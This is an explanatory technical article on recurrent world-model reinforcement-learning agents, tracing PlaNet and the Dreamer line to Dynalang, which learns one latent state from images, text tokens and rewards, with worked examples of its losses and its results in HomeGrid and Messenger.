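# Joint language, video and reward prediction in recurrent world-model agents

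## What is a recurrent world-model agent, and why would it predict words?

A recurrent world-model agent is a program that learns by trial and error to act in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated house, and also learns a predictive model of that environment. This world model estimates what the agent will observe next, and often what reward it will get, if it takes a given action. The model is called recurrent because its central network updates a summary of the past at every time step. The agent also practises inside the model by generating sequences of predicted situations and adjusting its behaviour to do well in them. Early agents of this kind worked mainly from images. *Learning to Model the World With Language* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2024) added text. Its agent, Dynalang, receives one image and one token (a word or a piece of a word) at every time step and learns to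 predict future images, words and rewards together.

### Acting on a partial view

Reinforcement learning treats behaviour as a loop. At each time step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, and chooses an action. The environment responds with the next observation and a reward, a number that scores how well the agent is doing. Picking up the right bottle might give a reward of 1, and every other step 0. The policy is the rule, in practice a neural network, that chooses an action based on the agent's information. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards weighted less. With a discount factor of 0.997 per step, for example, a reward 1,000 steps away has about a twentieth of the weight of an immediate one.

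An agent can learn all this without a world model, by trying actions and repeating those that led to rewards. But according to *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026), this method needs a great deal of interaction, which is slow or dangerous for a robot, and what the agent learns stays tied to one task's rewards. A world model represents how the environment changes separately from what the current task rewards, so one model can serve several tasks.

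The simplest mathematical version of the loop assumes that each observation reveals everything relevant about the environment, but a camera image does not. An agent facing the kitchen sink can't see the living room, and the right action in a hallway can depend on what the agent saw before it got there, even if the hallway looks the same. This is called partial observability, and it means the agent needs some kind of memory.

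Suppose a bottle is in either the kitchen or the living room, with probability 0.5 for each. The agent glances into the kitchen and sees no bottle. If the bottle were there, a glance would reveal it 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the kitchen now has weight 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and the living room 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Dividing both by their sum gives 1/6 (about 0.17) for the kitchen and 5/6 (about 0.83) for the living room. The agent then steps back into the hallway, where the camera shows a bare wall. The wall gives no information about the bottle, so the probabilities should not change, and the agent still needs them to choose a door.

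That pair of numbers is a belief state, which gives the probability of each possible state of the environment given all observations and actions so far. An agent with the correct belief state can discard its history, because the history contains nothing more that would help it choose the best next action.

An agent cannot update its beliefs exactly when its observations are images and nobody has listed the possible states or their probabilities, so a network has to learn a substitute. In *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) trained an encoder to infer what they call an approximate belief over the hidden state from the agent's history. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) call such a learned state "belief-like" in their survey *World Models*. These qualifiers are fair because no unit in the network is labeled "kitchen, 0.17". People use "the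 agent's belief" to mean probabilities over unobserved facts that its internal state encodes and that its predictions and actions use. Researchers have to show that the network encodes these probabilities.

### One time step of the model

PlaNet, a 2018 agent by Hafner and colleagues, introduced the recurrent state-space model (RSSM), which Dynalang still uses. The RSSM's latent state, a vector of numbers that summarises what has happened so far, has two parts. The model computes the memory h_t from the previous step by a fixed calculation and draws the code z_t at random. Hafner and colleagues found both parts crucial. Without the random draw, the model can't represent several possible futures, and a planner easily exploits its errors. The model has trouble keeping information over many steps if it uses only random draws.

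The agent in the hallway chooses to walk back into the kitchen, this time to see the whole room.

1. **Memory.** The model computes h_t from the previous memory, the previous code and the last action: h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}). The new image plays no part yet.
2. **Prior code.** From h_t alone the model computes probabilities over possible codes and draws one, ẑ_t. This is its guess about what is coming. A well-trained model would give about 1/6 to codes for a kitchen with a bottle and 5/6 to codes for a kitchen without one.
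3. **Posterior code.** The image arrives. An encoder combines it with h_t and produces z_t, which now reflects whether the bottle is there. In Dynalang the encoder also takes in the current token.
4. **Decoders.** Separate output networks turn the pair (h_t, z_t) back into an image, a reward and a flag for whether the episode goes on. Dynalang adds a decoder for the token.
5. **Action.** The policy reads the same pair and picks the next action, and the cycle starts again.

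Training pushes the prior towards the posterior by penalising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a measure of how poorly one probability distribution approximates another. In the kitchen example, if the posterior puts all its probability on the correct answer, the penalty is −ln(1/6), about 1.79, when the bottle is there and −ln(5/6), about 0.18, when it is not. The average penalty over many such kitchens is lowest when the prior gives the true odds. Because the prior depends only on h_t, those odds have to be recoverable from the memory. This is the main reason to expect a trained RSSM to carry something like a belief, although a network of limited size, trained on limited data, may get the odds wrong.

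The prior also lets the agent practice without the environment. To produce an imagined rollout, the model skips step 3 and uses ẑ_t in place of the posterior code. The policy picks an action, the memory updates, the model draws another prior code, and the reward decoder predicts the reward. Of many rollouts that start in the hallway and enter the kitchen, about one in six should contain a bottle. Rollouts take little compute because the model doesn't need to generate images. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) ran 2,500 rollouts of 15 steps each in parallel on one graphics processor. A second network, the critic, estimates the rewards after the last step.

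### From *World Models* to DreamerV3

The modern line begins with Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), who in *World Models* trained one network to compress each frame of a game into a code, a recurrent network to predict the next code, and a very small controller to choose actions from the code and the recurrent network's memory. In a car-racing game, the controller had 867 adjustable numbers and scored 906 on average with both inputs, against 632 with the code alone. In a second game, where the player dodges fireballs, they trained the controller entirely inside the learned model. It then survived for about 1,100 time steps in the real game, where 750 counts as a solution. Their encoder used only the current frame. PlaNet's RSSM, later in 2018, let the memory inform the code as well, but PlaNet still chose each action by searching through candidate sequences. In *Dream to Control*, Hafner, Lillicrap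 and colleagues (2019) replaced the search with a policy and a critic trained on imagined rollouts, and named the agent Dreamer. DreamerV2 (2020) switched to discrete codes, in which each entry takes one of a fixed set of values, and reached human-level scores on a benchmark of 55 Atari games. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presented DreamerV3, which handled more than 150 tasks with one configuration and collected diamonds in Minecraft without human demonstrations. Lin and colleagues built Dynalang on DreamerV3. Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), replaces the recurrent design with a single transformer, the type of network behind large language models.

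Ha and Schmidhuber also found that the model's predictions could be badly wrong, a standing weakness of the approach. In early runs, the controller learned to move in a way that kept the model's monsters from ever firing, which did not work in the real game. When they set the model's randomness to the lowest level they tried, the controller scored 2,086 out of a possible 2,100 inside the model but 193 in the real game, slightly below the 210 scored by random play.

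### Why words belong in the prediction

In the hallway example, the agent puts the probability that the bottle is in the living room at 0.83. If someone who is right nine times out of ten then says the bottle is there, the same arithmetic as before raises the probability to 0.98. So a sentence can substitute for looking into a room the agent has not entered, provided the agent has learned what the sentence implies.

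The most direct method feeds the text to the policy and uses reward to teach it which actions go with which words. This is reasonable for a command like "pick up the blue block", which nearly specifies the action. Lin and colleagues doubt that it works well for other kinds of language, such as "I put the bowls away". An agent that is cleaning up should move on to the next chore, while one that is serving dinner should fetch the bowls. The right action depends on the task and on much else about the situation. What the words imply about future observations varies far less, since an agent that opens the cupboard will see bowls whatever its task.

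A policy that receives both the sentence and the task could in principle learn the right response to every combination, but it would have to learn from reward, which may come once in an episode or not at all. A world model can learn at every step by comparing its prediction with the next input from the environment. The agent can also use the same fact about the cupboard for both cleaning and making dinner, though it must open the cupboard occasionally to check its predictions about what is inside. Lin and colleagues hypothesize that mapping text directly to actions is difficult, and how much prediction helps in practice has to be tested by experiment.

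A sentence such as "The top left button turns off the TV" also helps the agent predict what an action will do. An instruction such as "get the bottle" helps it predict that it will be rewarded for getting the bottle.

The bowls example gives a reason to feed text into the world model, but not to predict it. An agent could take in the sentence about the bowls, predict only images and rewards, and still benefit. The reason to predict the words as well is the effect on the latent state. A model that has to reproduce each token must keep information about it in its state, even when no image or reward has yet shown that the token matters. A model that has to predict upcoming tokens also benefits from connecting what the agent has seen with what people are likely to say. In HomeGrid, a simulated house built by Lin and colleagues, the agent had seen plates on the kitchen counter at step 30. Given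 the opening "the plates are in the", the model rated "kitchen" the most likely next token.

### Reading a state made of numbers

This link from sight to words interests people who want to inspect agents, because a latent state is a long list of unlabeled numbers. An image decoder gives imperfect access to it. Ha and Schmidhuber's reconstructed frames, for example, sometimes showed the wrong number of monsters. Even an accurate picture can leave out information in the latent state. A decoded view of the hallway shows a wall but not the 0.83 for the living room, which a decoded sentence about where the bottle is might reveal.

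A more traditional tool is the probe, a separate network trained to read one chosen fact from the latent state. To build one for the bottle, a researcher would record the pair (h_t, z_t) at many moments in the hallway, note which room held the bottle each time, and train a small classifier to predict the room from the recorded states. If the classifier does well on new episodes, the state contains the information. The probe's accuracy alone can't show whether the policy uses that information.

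A probe must not alter the model it measures. Neural networks learn by passing an error signal, the gradient, backwards from the output through every part that contributed to it, and adjusting each part slightly to reduce the error. The probe's errors would therefore train the world model to store the bottle's location in a form that is easier for the probe to read. A stop-gradient prevents this by passing the world model's numbers to the probe unchanged and blocking the gradient from passing back.

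The Dreamer agents use the same device in training. The prior and posterior should agree, but training should not make good posterior codes worse to match a poor early prior. Hafner and colleagues therefore computed the mismatch penalty twice in DreamerV2. One copy, weighted 0.8, had a stop-gradient on the posterior, so it updated only the prior. The other, weighted 0.2, had a stop-gradient on the prior, so it updated only the posterior.

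In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, the journal version of the DreamerV3 work, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) used stop-gradients on 14 tasks to keep one of two sets of error signals from shaping the latent state: those from predicting reward and value, or those from reconstructing the observations. DreamerV3's performance depended mostly on the reconstruction signals. For this kind of agent, then, what the decoders have to reproduce strongly influences what a useful state contains.

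Unlike a probe, Dynalang's token decoder sends its errors back into the world model, so learning to produce words also changes the state that the words come from. The decoder also has a different target. A probe for the bottle's location trains on where the bottle is, whereas the decoder trains on the tokens that arrived, which may be wrong because people can be mistaken about where the bottle is. Whether the decoder's output matches the probabilities the agent acts on needs separate evidence.

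## How does Dynalang learn one state from words, images and rewards?

Dynalang learns its latent state from six training signals at once. Lin and colleagues kept DreamerV3's policy training method and changed the world model to handle text.

### One image and one token per step

In HomeGrid, the image shows the nine grid cells around the agent at 64 by 64 pixels. The token is one of the 32,100 entries in the vocabulary of T5, a language model from Google. "The bottle is in the living room" has seven words, so it takes at least seven time steps to arrive, during which the agent can cross seven cells. The model receives padding in place of a token when nobody is speaking, and an image of zeros when there is text but no picture.

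The word and the picture that arrive together may be unrelated. For example, the agent may receive "bottle" while it faces a bare wall. Lin and colleagues argue that this does no harm, provided the state holds the information from both, because the model has to predict the future from everything it has received so far. They therefore don't need a separate procedure for cutting video and text into matching pieces.

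The model's memory has to assemble each sentence from tokens spread over several steps and keep the result until it becomes useful. HomeGrid repeats the current instruction every 20 steps, which helps, but it gives most hints at random moments while the agent is moving. When the agent finishes a task, HomeGrid cuts off the current sentence and starts the next instruction, so the model also has to handle incomplete sentences. For some text, the agent waits instead. HomeGrid holds it in place while supplying up to 28 tokens about how the trash bins open, and the game Messenger provides its entire written manual before play begins.

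### From the pair to a code

The world model has three parts:

- Sequence model: ẑ_t, h_t = seq(z_{t−1}, h_{t−1}, a_{t−1})
- Encoder: z_t ~ enc(x_t, l_t, h_t)
- Decoder: x̂_t, l̂_t, r̂_t, ĉ_t = dec(z_t, h_t)

Here x is the image, l the token, r the reward, c the flag for whether the episode continues, and a the action. A hat marks a prediction, and ~ marks a random draw.

The sequence model is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network that computes how much of each memory entry to keep and how much to replace. In HomeGrid, the memory h_t has 4,096 entries and the whole model has 281 million parameters. The encoder passes the image through a convolutional network, the standard design for images, and passes the token through five ordinary layers. It then combines both outputs with h_t to produce the posterior code z_t.

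The model computes h_t before the token arrives, so the token can enter the latent state only through z_t, which feeds into h_{t+1}. If the encoder leaves a word out of z_t, the recurrent state never receives it.

The code is a list of variables, each of which takes one of a fixed set of values. DreamerV3 uses 32 variables, according to VITALab's (2023) summary of the agent. *DreamingV2* (2022), which takes its format from DreamerV2, gives each variable 32 possible values. A code with 32 variables of 32 values each can take 32^32 forms, or about 10^48. No variables are reserved for words or for pictures, so a single variable can respond to a combination of the two.

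Random draws cause a problem for training. Suppose a variable with two values has probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the model draws the first value, which it writes as (1, 0). The decoder's error depends on that (1, 0). Raising the 0.7 to 0.71 would almost never change the draw, so the ordinary gradient carries no information about which way the encoder should move. Dynalang uses the remedy that Hafner and colleagues used in DreamerV2, called straight-through gradients. The program passes the decoder this sum:

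draw + probabilities − sg(probabilities)

Here sg stands for stop-gradient. The two copies of the probabilities cancel, so the decoder receives exactly (1, 0). During backpropagation, the program treats the copy inside the stop-gradient as a constant, so the gradient for (1, 0) is passed to (0.7, 0.3). If a smaller first entry would have reduced the decoder's error, training lowers the 0.7. This gradient is approximate because the decoder never received 0.7, but it varies little from one draw to the next.

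### The six losses

A loss is a number that shrinks as the model improves. Lin and colleagues add up six of them:

| Loss | Formula | What it penalises |
|---|---|---|
| Image | ‖x̂_t − x_t‖² | Differences between the decoded and the actual image |
| Token | −ln p(l_t) | Low probability for the token that arrived |
| Reward | Cross-entropy of r̂_t with twohot(r_t) | Low probability for the reward that arrived |
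| Continue | Binary cross-entropy of ĉ_t with c_t | A wrong guess about whether the episode goes on |
| Regulariser | 0.1 × max(1, KL[z_t ‖ sg(ẑ_t)]) | Posterior codes that the prior did not anticipate |
| Prediction | 0.5 × max(1, KL[sg(z_t) ‖ ẑ_t]) | Priors that did not anticipate the posterior code |

The image loss sums the squared errors over 12,288 numbers (64 × 64 pixels in three colours). The token loss is a cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the decoder gave to the right token. This loss would be about 10.4 for a decoder that spread its probability evenly over all 32,100 tokens, and about 0.1 for one that gave the right token a probability of 0.9. Lin and colleagues put no separate weights on the two losses, so the balance between images and words depends on their units. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an error of 0.03 in every number gives an image loss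 of about 11, slightly more than the token loss from spreading probability evenly over all tokens.

HomeGrid uses one-hot tokens, which are just entries in a list, so the model has to learn their meanings from scratch. For Messenger and for a navigation task in scanned homes, where people phrase the same thing in many ways, Lin and colleagues ran each sentence through a small pretrained T5 model and used its output vector for each token. The token loss is then the squared error between the decoded vector and the actual one. In those environments the decoder doesn't produce probabilities over words, so anyone who wanted to read its output would have to find the word whose vector is closest.

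The reward loss treats the reward as a choice between fixed values, or bins, whose spacing grows with the size of the reward. If a reward falls between two bins, the target puts weight on both, hence the name "two-hot". For example, if the nearest bins to a reward of 1 were at 0.9 and 1.2, the target would put 2/3 on the lower bin and 1/3 on the upper, giving a weighted average of 1. The decoder also outputs a probability for each bin, so it can represent a five-in-six chance of no reward and a one-in-six chance of a reward of 1, whereas a network that outputs one number could only give the average, 0.17. Hafner and colleagues found in the DreamerV3 work that this method sped up the critic's learning, especially where rewards are rare, and used it to predict rewards too. It also keeps the size of the error signal from depending on whether an environment gives 1 point or 1,000.

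The regulariser and the prediction loss are the two copies of the mismatch penalty from DreamerV2. The prediction loss changes the prior, and the regulariser changes the posterior. DreamerV3 has the same pair under other names. Hafner and colleagues call Dynalang's prediction loss the "dynamics loss" and use "prediction loss" for the decoder losses. Dynalang's weights of 0.5 and 0.1 match those in the first version of DreamerV3, but Hafner and colleagues later raised the 0.5 to 1.

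The low weight of 0.1 helps avoid a problem with earlier agents of this family, which needed a different setting for each kind of environment. A detailed 3D scene contains much that doesn't matter for the task, so a strong regulariser helps by simplifying the code. In a 2D game, a few pixels may be the ball, and a strong regulariser might remove them. Hafner and colleagues found that a small weight, combined with the floor of 1 in the formula, worked for both.

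### Copying this word and predicting the next

The encoder receives the token l_t, and the token loss measures how well the decoder reconstructs l_t from the resulting state. A network could do this almost perfectly without understanding any English, by giving each token its own code. A low token loss therefore shows little more than that the state encodes the token.

Storing the word in the state still lowers the training loss. In HomeGrid, for example, the instruction "get the …" can end in bottle, fruit, papers or plates. Suppose all four are equally likely and each is one token. If the encoder leaves the object out of the code, the decoder can do no better than give each word a probability of 1/4, for a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. If the encoder stores the object, the posterior differs from the prior by the same amount, but the regulariser multiplies this difference by 0.1, so it adds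 at most 0.14 to the loss.

Lin and colleagues point out that Dynalang learns about the next token only by learning to predict the next representation. An ordinary language model instead trains directly on the probability it gave to the next token. Dynalang's prediction loss pulls the prior code ẑ_{t+1} towards the posterior code z_{t+1}, which reflects the next token. This comparison does not use the text decoder.

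To get a predicted word, a researcher has to draw a code from the prior and pass it through the token decoder. Suppose the text so far is "the plates are in the", and the next word is "kitchen" 70% of the time and "dining" 30% of the time. A well-trained prior gives those odds to codes for the two words. Each draw produces a code for only one of them, so the 70:30 split shows up only over many draws or in the prior's own probabilities. The decoder has also trained only on posterior codes, so the quality of its output for a prior code depends on how closely prior codes match posterior ones.

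The prior draws the 32 variables independently given the memory, which is fast but can produce inconsistent values. Suppose "kitchen" and "dining" are equally likely, and the encoder spreads the choice over two variables, so that both take their first value for "kitchen" and their second for "dining". Two independent draws would disagree half of the time, and the decoder would receive a code that stands for neither word. The regulariser discourages this encoding because the penalty is 2 × ln 2 (about 1.39) when the choice is spread over two variables, but only ln 2 (about 0.69) when it is stored in one.

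Predicting the next code is practical because a single comparison covers words, pictures and rewards. Lin and colleagues illustrate this in their slides on the work by removing inputs. Without text, the model is a video predictor, and without images it is a language model that works on codes. Training on text alone uses the second case. The drawback is that the prediction loss measures error in the code as a whole, with no separate term for whether the next word was right.

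Recent work on image-only agents suggests that it matters whether a model learns to reconstruct the current image or predict the next one. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) describes NE-Dreamer, which uses its inputs up to step t to predict the encoder's output for the image at step t + 1, instead of reconstructing the current image. It outperformed DreamerV3 on four memory-heavy tasks called Rooms, with models of 12 million parameters and five runs each. NE-Dreamer takes in no text, so this result does not show whether Dynalang would gain from an explicit loss on the next token.

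### A two-way code in numbers

Take a single code variable with two values, "bottle in view" and "no bottle in view". (Real variables carry no such labels.) The agent turns into the living room and the bottle is there, so the posterior is (0.99, 0.01). Suppose the model had made no use of the sentence about the bottle and its prior was (0.05, 0.95). The divergence is

0.99 × ln(0.99/0.05) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.95) ≈ 2.91.

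The value above is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The prediction loss is half of that value, about 1.46, and the regulariser is a tenth, about 0.29. The prediction loss trains the model to predict the bottle next time. The regulariser pushes the posterior towards the prior, which here makes the code slightly less definite about a bottle in plain view. Hafner and colleagues write in the DreamerV2 paper that limiting what the posterior takes from each image encourages the model to reuse information from earlier steps and makes it more robust to unfamiliar inputs.

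Now suppose the model did make some use of the sentence. Its prior is (0.6, 0.4), and a partly hidden bottle gives a posterior of (0.9, 0.1). The divergence is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23.

This is below 1, so both formulas replace it with 1, and the losses are 0.5 and 0.1 whatever the probabilities are. A constant has no slope, so only the decoder losses change the network at this step.

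A floor of this kind, which researchers call free bits or free nats, guards against collapse, where the encoder produces the same code for every image and every word. The prior could predict that code perfectly, so the divergence would be zero, but the code would be useless. The decoder losses penalize this, but early in training the decoder is poor, and making the codes predictable can be the easier way to reduce the total loss. With the floor in place, reducing the divergence below 1 nat doesn't lower the loss. The decoder losses still have to put information into the code, but the floor allows each step about 1 nat of surprise without increasing the loss.

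That allowance applies to the whole code. PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.categorical_kl_terms*, a ready-made version of the two losses, sums the divergence over all variables before applying the floor, to match DreamerV3's reference implementation. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) describes the same order. If each of the 32 variables diverged by 0.23 nats, the total would be about 7.2 nats and both losses would be active. The floor is high enough to cover the information in a coin flip (0.69 nats) but not in a choice between three equally likely rooms (1.10 nats).

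DreamerV3 also limits how large the divergence can get. Hafner and colleagues had noticed occasional spikes in these losses, which occur when the prior gives almost no probability to what then happens. They therefore mix 1% of a uniform distribution into each variable's distribution. Each variable has 32 possible values, so no value's probability can fall below about 0.0003, and a complete surprise in one variable adds at most about 8 nats to the divergence.

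The floor can distort the odds that the prior learns. In the earlier example, the kitchen holds a bottle one time in six. If nothing else about the next observation is uncertain, a prior with the correct odds has a divergence of 0.18 nats when the kitchen is empty. This is below the floor, so training does not adjust the prior. When the bottle is there, the divergence is 1.79 nats, and training raises the prior's probability p of a bottle. Empty kitchens do not lower it again, so p rises until −ln p equals 1, at p ≈ 0.37. Imagined kitchens would then contain a bottle more than twice as often as real ones. The problem is limited to steps where little is uncertain. If other details of the same step keep the total divergence above 1 nat, the true odds again give the lowest loss.

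### From "the bottle is in the living room" to a predicted reward

Lin and colleagues show an example from HomeGrid in which the agent had received the sentence "the bottle is in the living room" and the task "get the bottle". They ran the model forward from step 60 without new observations and decoded its predictions. The predicted images for steps 61 to 65 showed the bottle in the last corner of the living room. The predicted rewards were 0 for four steps and then 1, when the agent would pick up the bottle.

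None of the six losses directly trains Dynalang to match the word "bottle" with a picture of a bottle, so it has to learn that link from prediction over time. *VIGOR* (2026), which trains agents to cope with changes in a scene's appearance, similarly observes that DreamerV3's two divergence losses compare prior and posterior within one stream of observations, so they never require two views of the same scene to produce matching codes.

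As the tokens arrive, the token loss trains the encoder to put "bottle", "living" and "room" into successive codes, and each code feeds into the memory. At this point the model may have stored the words only as labels. Some steps later the agent enters the living room and sees the bottle. If the memory made no use of the sentence, the prior is wrong and the prediction loss is large. The stop-gradient keeps this loss from changing the current posterior code, but the gradient still flows through the prior into the memory, and from there into the codes of earlier steps. In HomeGrid, Lin and colleagues train on sequences of 256 steps and an episode lasts 100, so the gradient can reach the steps where the sentence arrived and adjust how the model encodes and stores it. Over many episodes, the model learns to use the words to predict what it will see in the living room.

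The model also has to learn how long a sentence is likely to stay true. At every step, HomeGrid moves each object to a new position with probability 0.05, so after 14 steps the chance that the bottle has stayed where it was is just under a half. A prior that remained certain of the bottle's position for the rest of the episode would increase the prediction loss.

The model learns what "get the bottle" means through the reward loss. HomeGrid gives a reward of 1 when the agent holds the object named in the instruction, so the reward decoder can predict the reward only if the state records both the instruction and what the agent is carrying. The model can learn what "the bottle is in the living room" means without any such reward.

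In another HomeGrid example, the text said that the papers and the bottle were in the living room, but not exactly where. Lin and colleagues ran the model twice with the same actions, ending in an attempt to pick up whatever was on the table. In one run, the decoded images showed the papers on the table and the model predicted a reward of 1. In the other, they showed the bottle and the model predicted no reward. The randomly sampled prior code determined which object was on the table. The predicted reward matched the images in both runs because the image decoder and the reward decoder use the same state. A model with separate states for images and rewards could have shown the bottle but predicted the reward for the papers.

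Lin and colleagues chose these rollouts as illustrations. The rollouts show that the model can use a sentence to predict an image and a reward, but not how often it succeeds.

### Training the policy on codes

The policy, or actor, and the critic both take (h_t, z_t) as input and learn entirely from imagined rollouts. Each update in HomeGrid samples 16 sequences of 256 recorded steps, computes the latent state at every step, and starts a 15-step rollout from each of these 4,096 states. HomeGrid's training ratio is 32, so each real step is used about 32 times, and the policy trains on roughly 480 imagined steps for every real one.

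Two small networks then fill in the reward and the continue flag for each imagined state. From these the program computes a λ-return, an estimate of the total future reward:

R_t = r_t + γ c_t ((1 − λ) V_{t+1} + λ R_{t+1}), with R_T = V_T at the last step.

V is the critic's estimate and γ is the discount factor. λ sets how much weight the imagined rewards get relative to the critic's estimate for the next state. For example, a rollout could be shortened to three states, with DreamerV3's γ of 0.997 and DreamerV2's λ of 0.95. In the first state, the agent stands in front of the bottle and picks it up. In the second, it holds the bottle and receives a reward of 1. The rollout ends at the third state, which the critic values at 0.2. Early in training, the critic still undervalues the second state, at 0.5.

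The return from the second state is 1 + 0.997 × 0.2, about 1.20. The return from the first is 0.997 × (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 1.20), about 1.16. With λ at 0, the first return would have relied on the critic's poor guess and been about 0.50. The critic is trained to predict these returns with the same two-hot method as the reward decoder. Its value for the final state lets the agent learn to head for a room more than 15 steps away.

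The actor learns from the difference between the return and the critic's estimate. If the critic valued the first state at 0.4, picking up the bottle returned 0.76 more than expected, and training raises the probability of that action in proportion to the difference. An action that led to a return of 0.1 would become less likely. When the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of returns in an environment is wider than 1, the program divides the difference by that range. This prevents large returns from outweighing the small bonus for varied actions, which keeps the agent exploring.

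These updates do not change the world model. Hafner and colleagues train the three networks in DreamerV3 concurrently without sharing gradients, and Lin and colleagues adopted the procedure unchanged. The actor's loss therefore has no direct influence on what the state contains. The task still shapes the state through the reward and continue losses, and through the experience that the actor's actions generate.

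The rollouts use neither the image decoder nor the token decoder. They can still contain language, because the codes that the prior learned to predict also represent the words likely to come next. After an imagined success, the next codes may represent the start of a new instruction, and the actor can practise responding to it.

The actor doesn't need decoded text in the real environment either. The token decoder shapes the latent state during training, but removing it from a trained HomeGrid agent would not change the probability of any action. LangRoom, an environment where the agent also speaks, is an exception. To help the agent cope with a large vocabulary there, Lin and colleagues train the actor to favour words that the token decoder rates as likely to come next.

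## Does predicting language help the agent act?

Lin and colleagues tested Dynalang in a household game, a game with written manuals, and a set of scanned homes. It outperformed the comparison agents in all three. The experiments give good evidence that Dynalang uses text, but they do not separate the benefit of predicting text from the benefit of reading it.

The main comparisons were with IMPALA and R2D2, two established agents without a world model. Each has an image network, a text network and an LSTM, which is a recurrent memory similar to Dynalang's GRU. Both learn to choose actions directly from reward, and both received the same kind of text as Dynalang.

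| Environment | Text | Steps of experience | Runs | Dynalang's parameters | R2D2's parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HomeGrid | Instructions and hints | 50 million | 2 | 281 million | 27 million |
| Messenger | Game manuals | 1, 25 and 50 million for the three stages | 2 | 148 million | 10 million |
| VLN-CE | Navigation instructions | 30 million | 3 for Dynalang, 2 for R2D2 | 268 million | 10 million |

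### Other ways to add text to DreamerV3

Dynalang inherits DreamerV3's world model and its training on imagined rollouts, which could give it an advantage unrelated to text. On the first stage of Messenger, Lin and colleagues therefore also compared it with six other ways of adding text to DreamerV3.

In Messenger, the agent is a courier on a 10-by-10 grid. *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (Nguyen and Lee, 2025) explains the rules in detail. In the first stage, three stationary entities, such as a ferry, a plane and a researcher, stand two steps from the agent. One is an enemy, one has a message and one is the goal. The agent has to go to the entity with the message, or to the goal if it starts with the message. The roles change from game to game, and only the manual gives them, in sentences such as "The plane has the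 classified report". If each entity is equally likely to have any role, an agent that ignores the manual and walks to one of the three will choose correctly a third of the time.

The six alternatives were:

- **Text for the policy only.** A GRU processes the manual and passes its final state to the policy. The world model receives only images.
- **One sentence at a time.** A pretrained network turns each sentence into a single vector for the world model.
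- **Images converted for T5.** A small network turns each image into ten token-like vectors, which a frozen T5 processes together with the manual.
- **Cross-attention.** T5 encodes the manual, and the image features determine how much weight each token gets.
- **Cross-attention with a trainable T5.** Training also adjusts T5's own weights.
- **Two-way cross-attention.** The text also determines how much weight each part of the image gets.

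Dynalang clearly outperformed all six, even though it learned its token vectors from scratch while the T5 versions started with a pretrained language model. This supports feeding the model one image and one token per step, at least for short manuals in a very simple game.

The first alternative seems the most relevant because it keeps the world model and removes the text from it, but DreamerV3's way of training its policy puts this version at a severe disadvantage. Suppose the right entity gives a reward of 1 and each wrong one gives −1. A world model that never receives the manual can only predict the average, about −0.33, for every entity. DreamerV3's policy learns entirely from rewards the world model predicts, so it would get no signal to prefer the plane when, according to the manual, the plane has the message. The poor result is therefore a good reason to give the world model the text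 when rewards depend on it, but it is not evidence that the world model should also predict the text.

The other five alternatives do feed text into the world model. Lin and colleagues don't specify whether these alternatives also had to reconstruct the text, so the comparison mainly tells us about how to combine text with images.

### Hints in HomeGrid

HomeGrid tests whether an agent can use sentences that don't tell it what to do. Its simulated house has a kitchen, a dining room and a living room. Each episode starts with two objects and two trash bins in random places, and the agent sees only the nine cells around it. The 38 tasks are of five types: finding an object or a bin, getting an object, putting an object in a bin, moving an object to another room, and opening a bin. Each completed task earns a reward of 1 and brings a new instruction, so the score is the number of tasks completed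 in 100 steps. The charts in Lin and colleagues' slides plot scores on a scale from 0 to 6.

The environment generates three types of hint from templates:

- **Future observations** describe where things are, where someone has moved them, or where they will soon appear.
- **Dynamics** hints give the action that opens a particular bin, which may be pressing a pedal, grasping or lifting. The right action changes from episode to episode.
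- **Corrections** consist of the sentence "no, turn around", which can appear when the agent has moved away from its target.

The agent could discover all of this by itself, but its first guess at how to open a closed bin has only a one-in-three chance of being right. A wrong guess breaks the bin, and one of the two bins, once broken, stays broken for the rest of the episode.

Lin and colleagues trained each agent with instructions alone and with instructions plus each type of hint. The house worked the same way in every condition. Dynalang scored higher with each type of hint than with instructions alone. R2D2 learned to use instructions and corrections, which are closely related to reward, but its performance fell as the language became more diverse. IMPALA struggled to learn the tasks at all.

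Dynalang's higher score with hints than without them is the most informative of these results. The network and training method were the same in both cases, so neither can explain the gain. The environment also gave no direct feedback on what the hints meant, so Dynalang must have learned that "the plates are in the kitchen" was useful for reaching the plates.

The contrast with R2D2 is harder to interpret. R2D2's decline fits Lin and colleagues' argument that reward is a weak signal for learning what descriptions mean. But R2D2 was about a tenth of Dynalang's size, and a smaller network may have more trouble picking out the useful tokens. Dynalang also outperformed R2D2 when both received only instructions, so its ability to use hints explains only part of its lead.

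### Manuals in Messenger

In the second stage of Messenger, one entity chases the agent, one runs away and one stands still. The manual describes these movements as well as the entities' roles. People wrote its templates, so the same entity can appear under several names. The total vocabulary is 1,125 words.

The third stage has five entities and six sentences. Two of the entities are decoys, enemies that look like the messenger and the goal. One sentence describes an entity that isn't there. For example, if one sentence describes a fleeing plane that has the message and another describes a chasing plane that is an enemy, the agent has to watch the two planes to work out which is which.

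Besides IMPALA and R2D2, Lin and colleagues compared Dynalang with EMMA, the original agent for this benchmark. EMMA's designers tailored it to grid games by giving it the entities' positions and a mechanism for linking text to those positions. It learns its policy directly from reward. In the second and third stages, every agent continued training from where it had finished the previous stage.

Dynalang learned faster than the other three agents and reached higher scores. On the third stage, Lin and colleagues report "non-trivial performance" for Dynalang and none for the others. Neither the manual nor the picture is sufficient alone on this stage, so the result is strong evidence that one general-purpose state can combine a manual with several steps of observed movement.

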